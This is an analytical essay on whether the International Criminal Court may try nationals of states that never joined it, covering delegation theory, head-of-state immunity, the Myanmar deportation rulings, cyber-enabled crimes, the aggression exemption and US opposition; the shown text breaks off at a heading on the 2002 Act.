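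The exemption was also poorly suited to attracting a new member, because it protected states that stayed out and so would have removed one of Washington's reasons to join. Jorgensen thinks the United States was unlikely to support the final treaty because American officials of every persuasion rejected the independence that the other side considered essential.

*The ICC and Non-party States* calls the main American objection "fairly narrow and specific". Scheffer said that his ten-year opt-out was meant to make American participation easier, and that the permanent members had agreed to it along with protection for non-party states. He was also prepared to accept that the Court could try Americans if the United States joined and then failed to prosecute them itself. France had voted for the treaty once it got its own opt-out.

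Many governments in Rome took the possibility of a deal seriously. Four days before the vote, IPS's *Preparing for a Victor's Court* (1998) reported that few delegates thought a Court without the United States was a real option, because it would lack American money and political support.

But voting for a treaty is much easier than joining it. With the exemption and a longer opt-out, Clinton's government might well have voted yes, or at least abstained. The Justice and Defense departments did not share Scheffer's willingness to let the Court try Americans, and nothing suggests that 67 senators did. Clinton later had the treaty signed with Article 12 unchanged, but advised against sending it to the Senate. So the United States probably would not have ratified the treaty even with the exemption. It might have been friendlier to the Court as a non-member, though even that would have depended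 on who governed in Washington after Clinton.

Winning that friendliness would have required a large concession. The amendment covered every state outside the treaty, so the exemption would not have been limited to Americans. A government could have sent its army into a member state and protected its soldiers from trial in The Hague just by staying out of the treaty, unless the Security Council acted. If the invader was a permanent member of the Council, it could have vetoed any such action.

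## Can a treaty lawfully reach nationals of countries that never joined?

The Rome conference refused to exempt nationals of non-party states from the Court's jurisdiction, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether it had the right to do so. The dispute is about Article 12, which lets the Court act if the accused is a member's national or the crime took place on a member's territory. Jurisdiction based on nationality is little disputed, because the accused's own government has consented. The objections are to jurisdiction based on territory when the accused comes from a state that has not consented.

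The other two routes to the Court also raise the question of consent. A country outside the treaty can expose another non-party's soldiers to prosecution by making a declaration under Article 12(3). Consent is less of a problem when the Security Council refers a situation under Article 13(b). The American law professor Madeline Morris, a careful critic of the Court, accepts in *High Crimes and Misconceptions* (2001) that UN members have arguably consented in advance, because the UN Charter commits them to cooperate with the Council's decisions on peace and security.

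### The links on offer in Rome

The International Law Commission's 1994 draft gave the Court automatic authority only over genocide. For other crimes, the state where the crime took place and the state holding the suspect both had to accept its jurisdiction. Most delegations later preferred automatic authority over every member, but they still had to decide which state's membership should count. *The Conferred Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court* (Sadat, 2023) traces the main proposals and defends the Court's reach. Sadat advised the Court's Prosecutor on crimes against humanity for ten years.

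| Proposal | What the Court would need | Could it try a non-party national for a crime in a member state? |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 draft (crimes other than genocide) | Acceptance by the territorial state and the state holding the suspect | Only if both accepted |
| Germany | No link to the place of the crime or the accused's nationality | Yes |
| South Korea | Acceptance by any one of four states: the territorial state, the accused's state, the victim's state or the state holding the suspect | Yes |
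| United Kingdom | For non-party nationals, consent of the territorial state and the state holding the suspect | Only if both consented |
| United States | Consent of the territorial state and the accused's state | Only if the accused's government agreed |
| Final text | Membership or acceptance by the territorial state or the accused's state | Yes |

Germany's proposal relied on universal jurisdiction. Its supporters reasoned that if any state could prosecute these crimes alone, wherever they happened, a group of states could create a court to do it for them. South Korea's proposal looked more modest but would have reached nearly as far. For example, a dictator who committed all his crimes in his own country would have come under the Court's jurisdiction as soon as he visited a member state for medical treatment.

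A proposal related to the American one would have required the Court to get a non-party state's consent before trying someone for an act that the state acknowledged as its own. A government could then have protected a soldier by admitting responsibility for what he did.

The final text dropped two of the four jurisdictional links South Korea had proposed, which left a gap in the court's jurisdiction over governments that attack their own people. Morris gives Pol Pot's Cambodia as an example.

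### A soldier from X in member state Y

Suppose that X has not joined the Court and Y has. A soldier from X is fighting in Y and shoots several prisoners.

Y can arrest, try and imprison him by itself, because a state may punish crimes on its soil whoever commits them. X can protest and pay for his lawyers, but it cannot normally stop the trial. X might have a better claim if Y had signed a status-of-forces agreement, which settles who may prosecute visiting troops.

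By joining the treaty, Y allows the Court to try the same soldier for the same killings. Y can still try him itself, and its courts keep their priority over the Court. The Court gets no authority over ordinary crime, so if the soldier also robs a shop, that remains a matter for Y or X. Y's one new duty is to arrest him and send him to The Hague if the judges issue a warrant.

X has no obligations to the Court under the treaty, so it does not have to surrender the soldier if he gets home. The 1949 Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners of war, do require X to prosecute him, but X would have that duty even if the Court did not exist.

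X is still worse off in practice, because its soldier risks arrest whenever he visits a member state. X can protect him by genuinely investigating the killings itself. This puts real pressure on X, but it is not a legal obligation.

If the soldier had shot the prisoners in X, the Court could act only if X accepted its authority or the Security Council referred the situation. If he had shot them in Z, another non-party state, a declaration by Z accepting the Court's authority would be enough. A missile fired from X that lands in Y is a harder case, because the conduct crosses a border.

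### Does the treaty bind X?

Sekulow and Ash (2020) argue in *The Issue of ICC Jurisdiction over Nationals of Non-Consenting, Non-Party States* that trying X's soldier does impose the treaty on X. Both worked for the American Center for Law & Justice, a legal advocacy group, and Sekulow was also counsel to President Trump. They rely on Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty cannot bind states outside it. They add that other states cannot use a treaty to change the United States' rights over its own nationals.

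The obvious reply is that the Court tries individuals, not states. Sekulow and Ash call this distinction contrived, because a state consists of its people and its territory. They count 91 Court members that have also accepted the Vienna Convention, and argue that these states broke their own commitments when they wrote Article 12. India's delegate made a similar complaint in 1998, saying that the Court had claimed the Vienna Convention as a victim before trying its first criminal.

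This argument is weak. If trying a national were the same as binding the state, Y could not prosecute a tourist from X for murder without X's consent. But states routinely prosecute foreigners, often under laws passed to carry out treaties. Kirsch wrote in 1998 that people who travel are subject to the local criminal law, including any part of it that comes from a treaty.

Morris concedes that the treaty places no "obligations" as such on outsiders. She thinks the Americans put their complaint too simply and should have said that the treaty takes away a right. On this view, X has a right not to have its nationals tried without a recognised legal basis, and a treaty between other states cannot remove that right. Her version is better, but it fails if Y's authority over its own territory gives the Court such a basis, because the treaty then takes no right from X.

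David Scheffer, who had made the original argument for the United States, wrote in 2020 that it now "holds very little credibility". He cited the nature of the crimes, the development of international criminal law and the long-standing principle that a state may punish crimes committed on its own territory.

American practice has also been hard to reconcile with the argument. Bosco Ntaganda, a national of Rwanda, which was not a member, surrendered at the American embassy there. The United States transferred him to the Court, which later convicted him of crimes in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Washington also supported the Court's investigation of Russians in Ukraine. Sadat observes that the United States and Israel have protested only when the Court claimed authority over their own nationals. China has been more consistent. In 2022 it raised the principle of state consent over the Court's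 work on Myanmar and the Philippines, where no Chinese national was at risk.

Customary international law depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires. If a government accepts trials of other countries' nationals without those countries' consent, it is harder to believe that it considers such consent a general legal rule. This inconsistency does not prove that the American position is wrong.

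### Can Y pass its authority to a court?

The simplest account of the Court's legal basis is delegation theory, under which Y already had authority over the soldier and allowed the Court to use that authority. The best-known defence of the theory is a 2003 article by the international lawyer Dapo Akande, which Sekulow and Ash wrote an article to refute.

Akande cited treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking and torture, which let a member prosecute a suspect it finds on its territory, with no exception for nationals of countries that have not joined. The United States used this power in the 1980s against Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese hijacker. It convicted him of hostage-taking, among other crimes, although Lebanon had not joined the treaty on hostages.

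These treaties are evidence against the claim that a treaty can never affect foreigners whose states stayed out. They are weaker precedents for delegating jurisdiction to an international court, because in each case a national court holds the trial. Morris also doubts that they create authority over outsiders. She reads them as proposals for a new customary rule, which other states can accept or reject. Lebanon did not protest in the Yunis case, whereas the United States has protested about the Court from the start. The American prosecutors of Yunis also relied on universal jurisdiction and on the American nationality of some of the victims, not on the treaties alone.

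Akande pointed to the European Union to show that states can share criminal authority with an international court. A national judge in a criminal case can ask the EU's court to rule on a point of EU law, even if the accused comes from outside the Union. This is a modest precedent, because the EU court answers only the legal question and leaves the verdict to the national judge.

Akande's strongest argument was that if universal jurisdiction lets any state prosecute genocide alone, it would be "extraordinary and incoherent" for the law to stop several states from doing it together. He also noted that the United States had supported the Yugoslav tribunal and the Special Court for Sierra Leone. Both tried people whose own states had not consented, including Slobodan Milošević of Serbia and Charles Taylor of Liberia.

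### Morris's objection

Two years before Akande, Morris argued that a trial in The Hague differs from a trial in Y. She distinguished cases that are only about individual guilt, such as that of a soldier who shoots prisoners against orders, from cases about official policy. If X ordered its pilots to bomb a power station and maintains that the bombing was lawful, a pilot's trial is in substance a dispute between X and Y.

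States rarely let judges settle disputes of this kind without their consent. The International Court of Justice needs the consent of both sides. In the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954, it declined to rule because Albania's rights were the subject of the dispute and Albania had not agreed to take part. The UN's law of the sea treaty lets members exclude military activities from compulsory rulings, and world trade rules have a security exception. The Rome Statute has no equivalent for non-party states.

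Morris gave three main reasons why a country might accept its national's trial in another country's courts but object to one in The Hague. A court has to convict or acquit, so it lacks the room for compromise that negotiation allows. An international verdict carries more prestige, so it does more political damage. And an international court's decisions shape the law for everyone, with no legislature to correct them. She did not think a sensible prosecutor would remove the risk. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, respected lawyers accused NATO members of war crimes, and the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor said she would look into the charges.

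In her best example, France is holding an American for a crime committed in France, and the United States has no grounds to object. France then offers to send him to Libya for trial in exchange for a French prisoner there. Libya has no connection with the crime and may want the American as a bargaining chip. If France's authority to try him comes from its interest in crimes on its own soil, it is hard to see how Libya could acquire that authority in a trade.

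This shows that a state cannot give its jurisdiction to anyone it likes, as if it were property. But Libya is a poor comparison for the Court, because many states elect the Court's judges, no single state controls it, and it must defer to genuine proceedings in the United States. Morris accepted that a large membership reduces the danger of abuse, but she worried that sixty states, the number needed to start the Court, could one day belong to a single bloc.

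She also compared delegation to a creditor's transfer of a debt, which contract law usually allows only if it does not add materially to the debtor's burden. She argued that a trial in The Hague adds to X's burden. She did not claim that contract law applies here, and the comparison is not very persuasive, because X and Y have no contract over crimes committed in Y.

Morris is right that trying X's pilot for carrying out official policy would judge X's conduct, whatever the indictment calls it. But a trial in Y would do the same, and she does not deny that Y may hold one. The extra harm to X comes mainly from the Court's prestige and influence, and she does not identify an established rule that protects a state from an embarrassing verdict. *Monetary Gold* does not supply one, because it concerns a court that rules on the legal rights of states, whereas the Court can imprison the pilot but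 cannot order X to do anything.

An exemption for official policy would also exclude many of the gravest cases, because a crime against humanity, by definition, carries out the policy of a state or an organisation. Morris knew this and called a court that depended on the accused's government a "dismal prospect". Her argument gives a state good reason to dislike the Court, but it is much weaker support for the claim that the Court is unlawful.

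### What the precedents prove

Morris had a stronger argument when she said that no earlier court had done this. The Yugoslav and Rwandan tribunals got their authority from the Security Council. The Tokyo tribunal had Japan's consent, because Japan accepted the trial of war criminals when it surrendered.

Nuremberg is a more disputed precedent. Its judges said that the Allies had "done together what any one of them might have done singly", and defenders of the Court often quote this to support delegation. But the four Allied powers had taken over the government of Germany in June 1945, and Morris argues that they consented on Germany's behalf. Sadat cites lawyers of the 1940s who saw Nuremberg as a genuine international court acting for the whole community of states. A 1949 UN study called the judges' statement "far from clear", which is fair. Nuremberg is good evidence that states can create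 a criminal court by treaty, but poor evidence that they can do so over the objections of the accused's government, because Germany had no independent government to object.

The Special Court for Sierra Leone, created after Morris wrote, is a better precedent. The UN and Sierra Leone set it up by agreement in 2002, and it convicted Taylor without Liberia's consent. The Security Council had asked for the agreement, so even this court had more backing than a treaty among some states would have given it.

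The lack of precedents does not by itself make the ICC's jurisdiction over these nationals unlawful. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, after a French and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas, the Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to try a French officer. It held that a state challenging another's jurisdiction must show a rule against it. Michael Scharf relied on this in 2001 to argue that the ICC's critics must show a rule prohibiting its jurisdiction. Morris replied that the judges in *Lotus* had still taken care to fit Turkey's claim into an accepted category, and that a new kind of jurisdiction can't be lawful merely because nobody has thought to forbid it. She is right, but territorial jurisdiction is the most widely accepted category, and Article 12 changes who exercises it without enlarging it. The case for delegated territorial jurisdiction is therefore stronger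 than the case for delegated universal jurisdiction.

It also avoids another of her objections, that some crimes in the Rome Statute, such as conscripting child soldiers, were not subject to universal jurisdiction. This matters much less if members are delegating authority over their own territory rather than universal jurisdiction, because Y can make conscripting children a crime on its soil whether or not the rest of the world agrees.

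### When Y has promised not to prosecute

If the Court's power comes from Y, the Court should presumably have no more power than Y did. Akande accepted that delegation has limits. Monique Cormier, who published a book in 2020 on the Court's authority over non-party nationals, also defends delegation in a limited form.

Michael Newton, an American law professor, took the idea much further. Afghanistan had agreed to let the United States prosecute American troops there, and Palestinian negotiators had accepted in the Oslo Accords of the 1990s that the Palestinian Authority would have no criminal jurisdiction over Israelis. Newton concluded that because Afghanistan and the Palestinians had already given up these powers, they could not give them to the Court.

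Germany made the same argument about Palestine to the Court's judges in 2020, although it had proposed universal jurisdiction in 1998.

The judges have not accepted Newton's view. In April 2019, pre-trial judges held that the agreement between Afghanistan and the United States did not remove the Court's jurisdiction, although they refused, for other reasons, to allow an investigation. The appeals judges reversed that refusal in 2020. In February 2021, a majority of another pre-trial panel held that the Oslo Accords did not affect the Court's territorial jurisdiction. The Prosecutor had argued in both situations that such agreements might make it harder for a state to cooperate with the Court, but that they did not limit what the Court could try.

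This seems the better view, at least for an ordinary status-of-forces agreement. A state that promises not to prosecute certain people has restricted how it will use its authority, but it still governs the territory. If such a promise could bind the Court, two governments could agree in advance to exempt a whole army from its jurisdiction. The Oslo Accords are a harder case, because people disagree about whether Palestine had the authority in the first place.

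### Authority from the international community

Sadat argues that the Court's members acted together to confer authority on a new institution, which enforces international law for the international community as a whole. She calls this "collective conferral", and she rejects the idea that the Court borrows its powers from each member. States create international courts, she says, to do things that no national court can do. They created the International Court of Justice, for example, because no country's courts could settle most disputes between governments. On her account, collective conferral would have allowed the International Criminal Court to reach everyone in the world, and Article 12 is a limit that the negotiators chose to impose.

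Her theory explains some things that delegation doesn't. For example, when she wrote, Ukrainian law had no offence of crimes against humanity. If Ukraine could delegate only the powers its own courts had, the Court could not try Russians for crimes against humanity committed there. This strict version of delegation would require the Court to check the domestic law of every country where it worked, which the negotiators can hardly have intended. A looser version avoids the problem, because Ukraine always had the right under international law to create the offence.

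Collective conferral also fits the Security Council's referrals, which need not involve any ICC member's territory. But the Council's powers under the UN Charter could be enough to explain those referrals.

It is hard to say who speaks for the international community. The Court's members are a majority of the world's states, but India, China and the United States have never agreed that those members may act for them. Morris raised this problem about any treaty that claims to bind everyone for the good of humanity, because states disagree about what that good is and who should bear the burden. Sadat answers that the crimes themselves are already part of customary law, which binds non-members too. That is a good reason to hold individuals to the rules, but it does not show that non-members have accepted this particular court.

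The Court's judges have not adopted Sadat's theory as clearly as she suggests. In a 2019 decision on Myanmar, they said that members had "transferred" to the Court the territorial jurisdiction they have under international law. This is ordinary delegation theory, though Sadat calls the reasoning slightly confused.

Both theories lead to the same conclusion about the soldier who shoots prisoners in Y, but delegation is easier to defend to X because X has to accept only that Y has authority over crimes in Y. The choice between the theories matters much more when Y's own courts could not have tried the accused.

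### Presidents and ministers in office

Suppose that X's president ordered the shootings. Y cannot try him while he is in office, because serving heads of state and foreign ministers have personal immunity from other countries' courts. In 2002 the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium had broken international law by issuing an arrest warrant for the Congolese foreign minister. If the ICC has only the powers that Y could use, it would seem unable to try the president either.

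Two articles of the Rome Statute deal with immunity, and they are hard to reconcile. Article 27 removes any immunity that would stop the Court from trying someone. Member states accepted this for their own leaders when they joined, but states that never joined did not. Article 98(1) says that the Court may not ask a member to hand someone over if doing so would violate another state's immunity, unless that state waives it. Akande reads Article 98(1) as protecting the leaders of non-party states. Sadat, who also cites Cormier for this reading, objects that it would protect Russia's leaders even if every other country joined.

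The Court had to decide this question in the case of Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan. Sudan was not a member, but the Security Council had referred Darfur to the Court, and the judges issued warrants for his arrest in 2009 and 2010. In 2017 he attended an Arab League summit in Jordan, which is a member. Jordan did not arrest him. It argued that he was immune because the treaty could not take away the rights of a state outside it, and the Security Council had not clearly removed his immunity.

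On 6 May 2019 the appeals judges unanimously held that Jordan should have arrested him. They found that customary law had never recognised a head of state's immunity before an international court. They reasoned that the equal power of other states limits a national court, which exercises the power of one state, but not an international court, which acts for the international community as a whole. This argument is much closer to Sadat's theory than to delegation.

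The judges had some support from the 2002 Belgian case, in which the International Court of Justice said that serving ministers could face "certain international criminal courts" that have jurisdiction over them, and gave the future ICC as an example. But the International Court did not say there whether the ICC would have jurisdiction over a minister whose state had not joined.

The ruling has two weak points. Very few international courts had ever tried to prosecute a serving head of state, so the lack of any practice of granting immunity proves less than the judges suggested. The Court also makes no arrests itself, so Jordan's police would have had to detain a visiting president, which immunity normally forbids. The Italian lawyer Paola Gaeta had earlier argued that the warrant for al-Bashir was lawful but that members had no duty to carry it out.

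The judges could have reached the same result more narrowly by holding that the Security Council's referral had removed al-Bashir's immunity. Akande had defended that view in 2009 and called the broader ruling "dangerous and unwise". Because the judges relied on customary law instead, their reasoning also applies to leaders whose countries the Council has never referred. The Court has since issued warrants for two such leaders, Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu.

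## How far does authority based on territory extend?

A soldier who shoots prisoners in a member state commits the whole crime there, but many crimes cross a border. The Court's judges first had to decide how to handle such crimes in the case of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. In 2017 about 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh during a campaign by Myanmar's army and police that reportedly killed 10,000 people. Almost all the violence took place in Myanmar, which has never joined the Court, but Bangladesh has been a member since 2010.

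### Where a deportation happens

In April 2018 the Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, asked the judges whether the Court could deal with the expulsion. Myanmar refused to take part in the proceedings, but in public statements it denied deporting anyone, cited the rule that a treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it, and accused the Prosecutor of seeking jurisdiction over Myanmar indirectly.

That September, a majority of pre-trial judges at the ICC (2018) ruled that the Court could act. They decided that "deportation or forcible transfer of population", in the treaty's list of crimes against humanity, described two crimes. If it described only one, driving people out of their villages would complete the crime, and the border would hardly matter. The judges pointed to the word "or" and to the written elements of the crimes, which pair deportation with removal to "another State" and forcible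 transfer with removal to another location. Older law also separated the two. The Nuremberg judges convicted people of deportation decades before forcible transfer appeared in lists of crimes against humanity.

On this reading, crossing a border is an element of deportation, one of the facts a prosecutor must prove. The Rohingya's entry into Bangladesh satisfied that element.

Article 12 requires that "the conduct in question occurred" on a member's territory. The judges held that it is enough if at least one element of the crime, or part of it, takes place there. Many countries' criminal laws work this way. China's code, for example, treats a crime as committed in China if either the act or its consequence takes place there, and Bangladesh's Supreme Court requires only that part of the crime happen in Bangladesh. The judges reasoned that the treaty's drafters meant the Court to have the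 same territorial reach as its members' courts. They added that the drafters had not limited deportation to expulsions from one member state to another.

One of the three judges, Marc Perrin de Brichambaut, disagreed about the timing. According to the ICC (2018) press release, he thought the Court could not yet rule on its jurisdiction, but that the Prosecutor could still ask for permission to investigate. She did so in July 2019.

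### Conduct, consequences and effects

A different panel of judges at the ICC (2019) gave permission that November, after looking more closely at the word "conduct". Article 12 uses "conduct" for events on land but "crime" for events on a ship or aircraft. A strict reading would count only the perpetrator's own actions on land, and the soldiers had acted only in Myanmar. The panel saw no reason for a stricter rule on land, and took both words to refer to the physical side of a crime (the *actus reus*).

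The physical side of a crime can include a consequence. A killing, for instance, requires a death as well as an attack. Deportation by coercion requires that the victims leave the country. If the Rohingya had stayed in Myanmar despite the violence, the crime would have been forcible transfer or attempted deportation. Their flight into Bangladesh was therefore part of the crime, even though they made the journey themselves. The same reasoning should cover a missile fired from a non-party state that kills people in a member state, since the deaths are part of the crime.

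The panel also surveyed the grounds on which national courts claim jurisdiction over crimes that cross borders. It treated the territorial jurisdiction that customary law allows states as the most that members could have passed on to the Court.

| Doctrine | When a state can claim the crime | Did the 2019 panel rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective territoriality | The crime starts abroad and is completed on its territory | Yes |
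| Subjective territoriality | The crime starts on its territory and is completed abroad | No, because the violence began in Myanmar |
| Ubiquity | Any part of the crime takes place on its territory | Yes |
| Constitutive element | At least one legal element occurs on its territory | Yes |
| Effects | The crime takes place abroad but has effects on its territory | No |

The effects doctrine is the most far-reaching of the five, and the panel noted that it developed mainly in competition law. It is usually traced to a 1945 American judgment involving the aluminium company Alcoa, which held that American law could apply to a foreign cartel whose agreements were meant to affect imports into the United States.

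One way to separate a consequence from an effect is to ask whether the crime would be complete without the event on the member's territory. Bangladesh has had to find land, food and security for hundreds of thousands of refugees. That burden is a serious effect, but a prosecutor does not have to prove it to convict someone of deportation. The border crossing is a consequence, because there would have been no deportation without it.

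This test depends heavily on how the treaty defines the crime. In 2018 the judges suggested that the Court might also have jurisdiction over Myanmar's alleged refusal to let the Rohingya return. The officials blocking their return are in Myanmar, and the main effect in Bangladesh is the refugees' suffering in the camps. But the judges were considering the crime of "other inhumane acts", which requires great suffering or serious injury, so they could treat that suffering as part of the crime. Drafters can therefore give the Court jurisdiction over harm suffered on members' territory by making that harm an element of the offence. This could also matter for a treaty on AI models that companies serve across borders.

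The 2019 panel did not go this far. It found a reasonable basis to investigate deportation and persecution, and saw no need to decide whether officials had committed other crimes. It also declined to set a general test for crimes that cross borders. The judges have therefore not settled whether a minor part of a crime is enough to give the court authority when that part is not one of the legal elements, or whether effects alone could be enough.

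### How good is the reasoning?

The conclusion about deportation is well supported, because crossing a border is part of the crime under any ordinary definition. Some of the supporting arguments are weaker.

If the Court could not hear crimes committed partly in a non-party state, it would lose cases like the missile strike. It could still try a foreign soldier who tortures a prisoner in a member state, because the entire crime happens there. The loss would be large, but the 2019 panel overstated it by saying that the Court could not hear war crimes cases from international conflicts involving non-party states.

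Myanmar and the panel also drew opposite conclusions from what the treaty leaves out. Myanmar quoted a Latin maxim that when the law means something, it says so, and pointed out that the treaty nowhere gives the Court authority over states that have not accepted it. The panel reasoned that because members had expressly exempted non-party states from the rules on aggression, they must have transferred their full territorial jurisdiction where they included no exemption. But members added the aggression exemption in 2010, so it is poor evidence of what negotiators meant by Article 12 in 1998.

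Scholars have disagreed about another part of the 2018 ruling. The judges relied on a 1949 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which held that the UN's fifty founding members could create an organisation whose legal existence did not depend on recognition by outsiders. They concluded that more than 120 states had done the same for the International Criminal Court. Their footnotes list legal writers who agree, some who disagree, and some who think the answer depends on how the Court and non-party states deal with each other in practice. The dispute matters less than it seems, because the judges accepted that legal existence does not automatically give the Court jurisdiction over everyone.

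In *The Territorial Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court*, Vagias (2011) finds it paradoxical that a court meant to protect values shared by all humanity normally bases its authority on territory, a rule that helped to consolidate the power of the nation state. His discussion of the effects doctrine covers conflicts between jurisdictions, the sovereignty of non-party states and the practical problem of collecting evidence. All three would become more serious if effects alone were enough to give the Court jurisdiction, because almost any large atrocity affects people in other countries.

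The 2019 panel tied the Court's reach to what its members could claim for themselves, which is a more cautious position than Sadat's theory of collective conferral. The panel's reasoning should also be easier to defend to non-party states, since many of them, including China, claim similar powers in their own criminal codes.

### What the ruling has achieved

The investigation covers crimes committed at least partly in Bangladesh since it joined the Court. According to the ICC's *Bangladesh/Myanmar* page, it also covers crimes committed partly on other members' territory, and future crimes, if they are sufficiently linked to the situation. Rohingya refugees strongly supported the investigation. The Court's Registry estimated that 202 of the submissions it received were made on behalf of about 470,000 people, although it could not verify the numbers. It reported that victims unanimously wanted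 the Court to investigate.

In November 2024 Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, requested an arrest warrant for Min Aung Hlaing, the head of Myanmar's military government, accusing him of deportation and persecution. A year later the judges had not announced a decision.

Even a conviction would cover only part of what happened. Killings, rapes and the burning of villages can count as the coercion that drove people out, but a murder committed entirely in Rakhine State is outside the Court's territorial jurisdiction, so the Prosecutor cannot charge it as murder. Myanmar's National Unity Government, which opposes the military, tried to close this gap in 2021 by declaring that it accepted the Court's jurisdiction over the whole country. The Court has not acted on the declaration. To do so, it would have to decide who can speak for Myanmar.

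### Crimes committed by computer

A cyberattack can be planned in one country, pass through servers in several others and kill people somewhere else. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) argues that existing law covers such attacks if they amount to genocide, a war crime or another offence in the treaty. Ordinary hacking and online fraud remain matters for national courts. The Office acknowledged that these questions had been only a marginal part of the Court's work.

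According to Altiorem's summary of the *Draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes under the Rome Statute*, the Court could have jurisdiction where conduct begins, is completed or causes harm on a member's territory. Data passing through a member's networks would not be enough by itself. This exclusion is sensible because internet traffic often takes routes that the sender does not choose, and a rule based on transit would give the Court jurisdiction over attacks with no other connection to its members.

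The reference to harm goes further. If a hacker in a non-party state disables a hospital in a member state and patients die, the deaths are part of the crime of killing, so the 2019 reasoning should apply. If the attack happens entirely elsewhere and only frightens people or disrupts business in the member state, jurisdiction would depend on the effects doctrine, which the judges have not adopted.

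The Office issued its final policy on 3 December 2025, according to the American Society of International Law. The policy also discusses how autonomous AI systems might affect criminal responsibility. Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes* notes that the policy does not expand the Court's jurisdiction. No policy could, because it records how the Prosecutor intends to argue, and the judges can disagree.

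### The opposite rule for aggression

The members themselves set a much stricter limit on the court's authority over the crime of aggression when they defined the crime at a review conference in Kampala, Uganda, in June 2010.

The definition of the crime of aggression covers only people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action, and only acts that are manifest violations of the UN Charter. Location was a difficulty from the start, because leaders usually order an invasion from their own capital, while its effects are felt in another country. In 2009 some delegates said it was best to let the Court decide what Article 12 meant for such cases.

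The five permanent members of the Security Council wanted the Council to control prosecutions for aggression. The United States, which attended the negotiations as an observer, argued that the UN Charter gave the Council the main responsibility for deciding whether an act of aggression had occurred. Most of the Court's member states refused to let the permanent members veto cases.

The compromise is in Article 15 bis, which *The Preconditions for the International Criminal Court to Exercise its Jurisdiction* reprints. The Prosecutor must first check whether the Security Council has found that the state concerned committed aggression. If the Council makes no finding within six months, the Prosecutor can proceed if the pre-trial judges approve, unless the Council orders a halt. In return, if a state is not a member, Article 15 bis(5) bars the Court from trying aggression "when committed by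 that State's nationals or on its territory". Member states can also opt out by filing a declaration. None of these limits applies if the Security Council refers the situation.

The exemption could be defended on principle. A court cannot convict a leader of aggression without finding that the leader's state used force unlawfully, so each trial would also be a judgment on the state. Morris's objection to judging official policy therefore applies to every aggression case. There was also a technical argument that the treaty's general rules on amendments already shielded a member that did not accept a new crime, and it would have been odd to give non-members less protection than members.

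The members adopted the package by consensus, but France and the United Kingdom wanted more certainty that it would not apply to them. When the Assembly of States Parties activated the Court's authority over aggression in December 2017, the two countries insisted on a resolution confirming that members that had not ratified the amendments were also exempt. Neither has ratified them, so the Court cannot prosecute the leaders of any of the five permanent members for aggression unless the Security Council refers a case.

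### Ukraine and a tribunal for one war

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the exemption prevented the Prosecutor from investigating the decision to invade. He could investigate what Russian forces did in Ukraine, because Ukraine had already accepted the Court's authority over war crimes and crimes against humanity on its territory. The exemption protected Russia's leaders because Russia was not a member, and it also ruled out a case based on Ukraine's territory because Ukraine was not yet a member. Ukraine's later ratification removed only the second obstacle. Russia could also veto a referral by the Security Council.

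Ukraine and its supporters therefore began planning a separate court. On 25 June 2025 Ukraine signed an agreement with the Council of Europe to create a Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states that expelled Russia in 2022. The tribunal's authority comes from Ukraine's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, much as delegation theory explains the authority of the International Criminal Court. It uses the Kampala definition of aggression, but without the exemption for non-party states.

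Immunity was the hardest legal problem. Sadat cites the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who argued in 2022 that President Vladimir Putin would be immune before a tribunal that the Security Council had not created. The agreement partly reflects this concern. The tribunal's prosecutor can prepare an indictment against Russia's serving president, prime minister or foreign minister, but the case must stop until that person leaves office or Russia waives the immunity. Generals and other senior officials lack this protection, and the tribunal can try them in their absence.

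The tribunal had not started hearing cases by the end of 2025. It gives Ukraine a way around the exemption, but only for one war and only after more than three years of negotiation. Another country invaded by a non-party state would have to find enough supporters to set up its own court.

### The 2025 review

In 2010 the members agreed to review the rules on aggression seven years after the Court gained authority over the crime. They met to do so at the UN in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed treating aggression like the other three crimes, so that the Court could act if either the attacked state or the accused's state was a member. The Court would then have had jurisdiction over an invasion of a member by a non-member.

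Without consensus, supporters needed the votes of two thirds of all members, or 84 of 125, to adopt the change. France and the United Kingdom were among those that resisted it, and critics argued that more states should first ratify the existing amendments. The session ended without a vote on the change, but members agreed by consensus to return to the question at another special session in 2029.

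The exemption helped the Kampala conference reach a consensus, and without it there might well have been no working rule on aggression. But it brought in few participants. The United States, Russia and China stayed outside the Court, and well under half of its members had ratified the amendments by the time of the review. This exemption, like the one Washington sought in Rome, gave outsiders no reason to join.

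The loss of coverage was much larger. If a non-party state invades a member, the Court cannot try its leaders for aggression. The same is true of a member's leaders if they invade a non-party state. The Court has never opened a case for aggression. Without the exemption, it could have charged Putin with starting the war, and Ukraine would not have needed a second tribunal to do so. Putin could still have avoided arrest by staying in Russia, so the practical loss in his case is smaller than the legal one.

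## How did the United States fight the Court from 2001 to 2008, and why did it ease off?

President Clinton signed the Rome Statute on 31 December 2000, three weeks before he left office. He thought the United States would have more influence over the Court as a signatory, but he did not want the treaty ratified as it stood. Congress's *American Servicemembers' Protection Act* (2002) quotes his advice that his successor should not send the treaty to the Senate "until our fundamental concerns are satisfied".

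On 6 May 2002 George W. Bush's administration told the UN that the United States did not intend to join the treaty and had no legal obligations arising from its signature. This ended the country's duty as a signatory not to undermine the treaty, shortly before the administration began asking governments around the world to promise never to hand over an American to the Court.

During the 2004 election campaign, Bush objected that "unaccountable judges, prosecutors" could put American troops and diplomats on trial. Tayler (2004) reported the remark in *Bush Administration Suspends Aid to Nations that Refuse to Shield Americans*, an investigation for *Newsday*.

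### The 2002 Act

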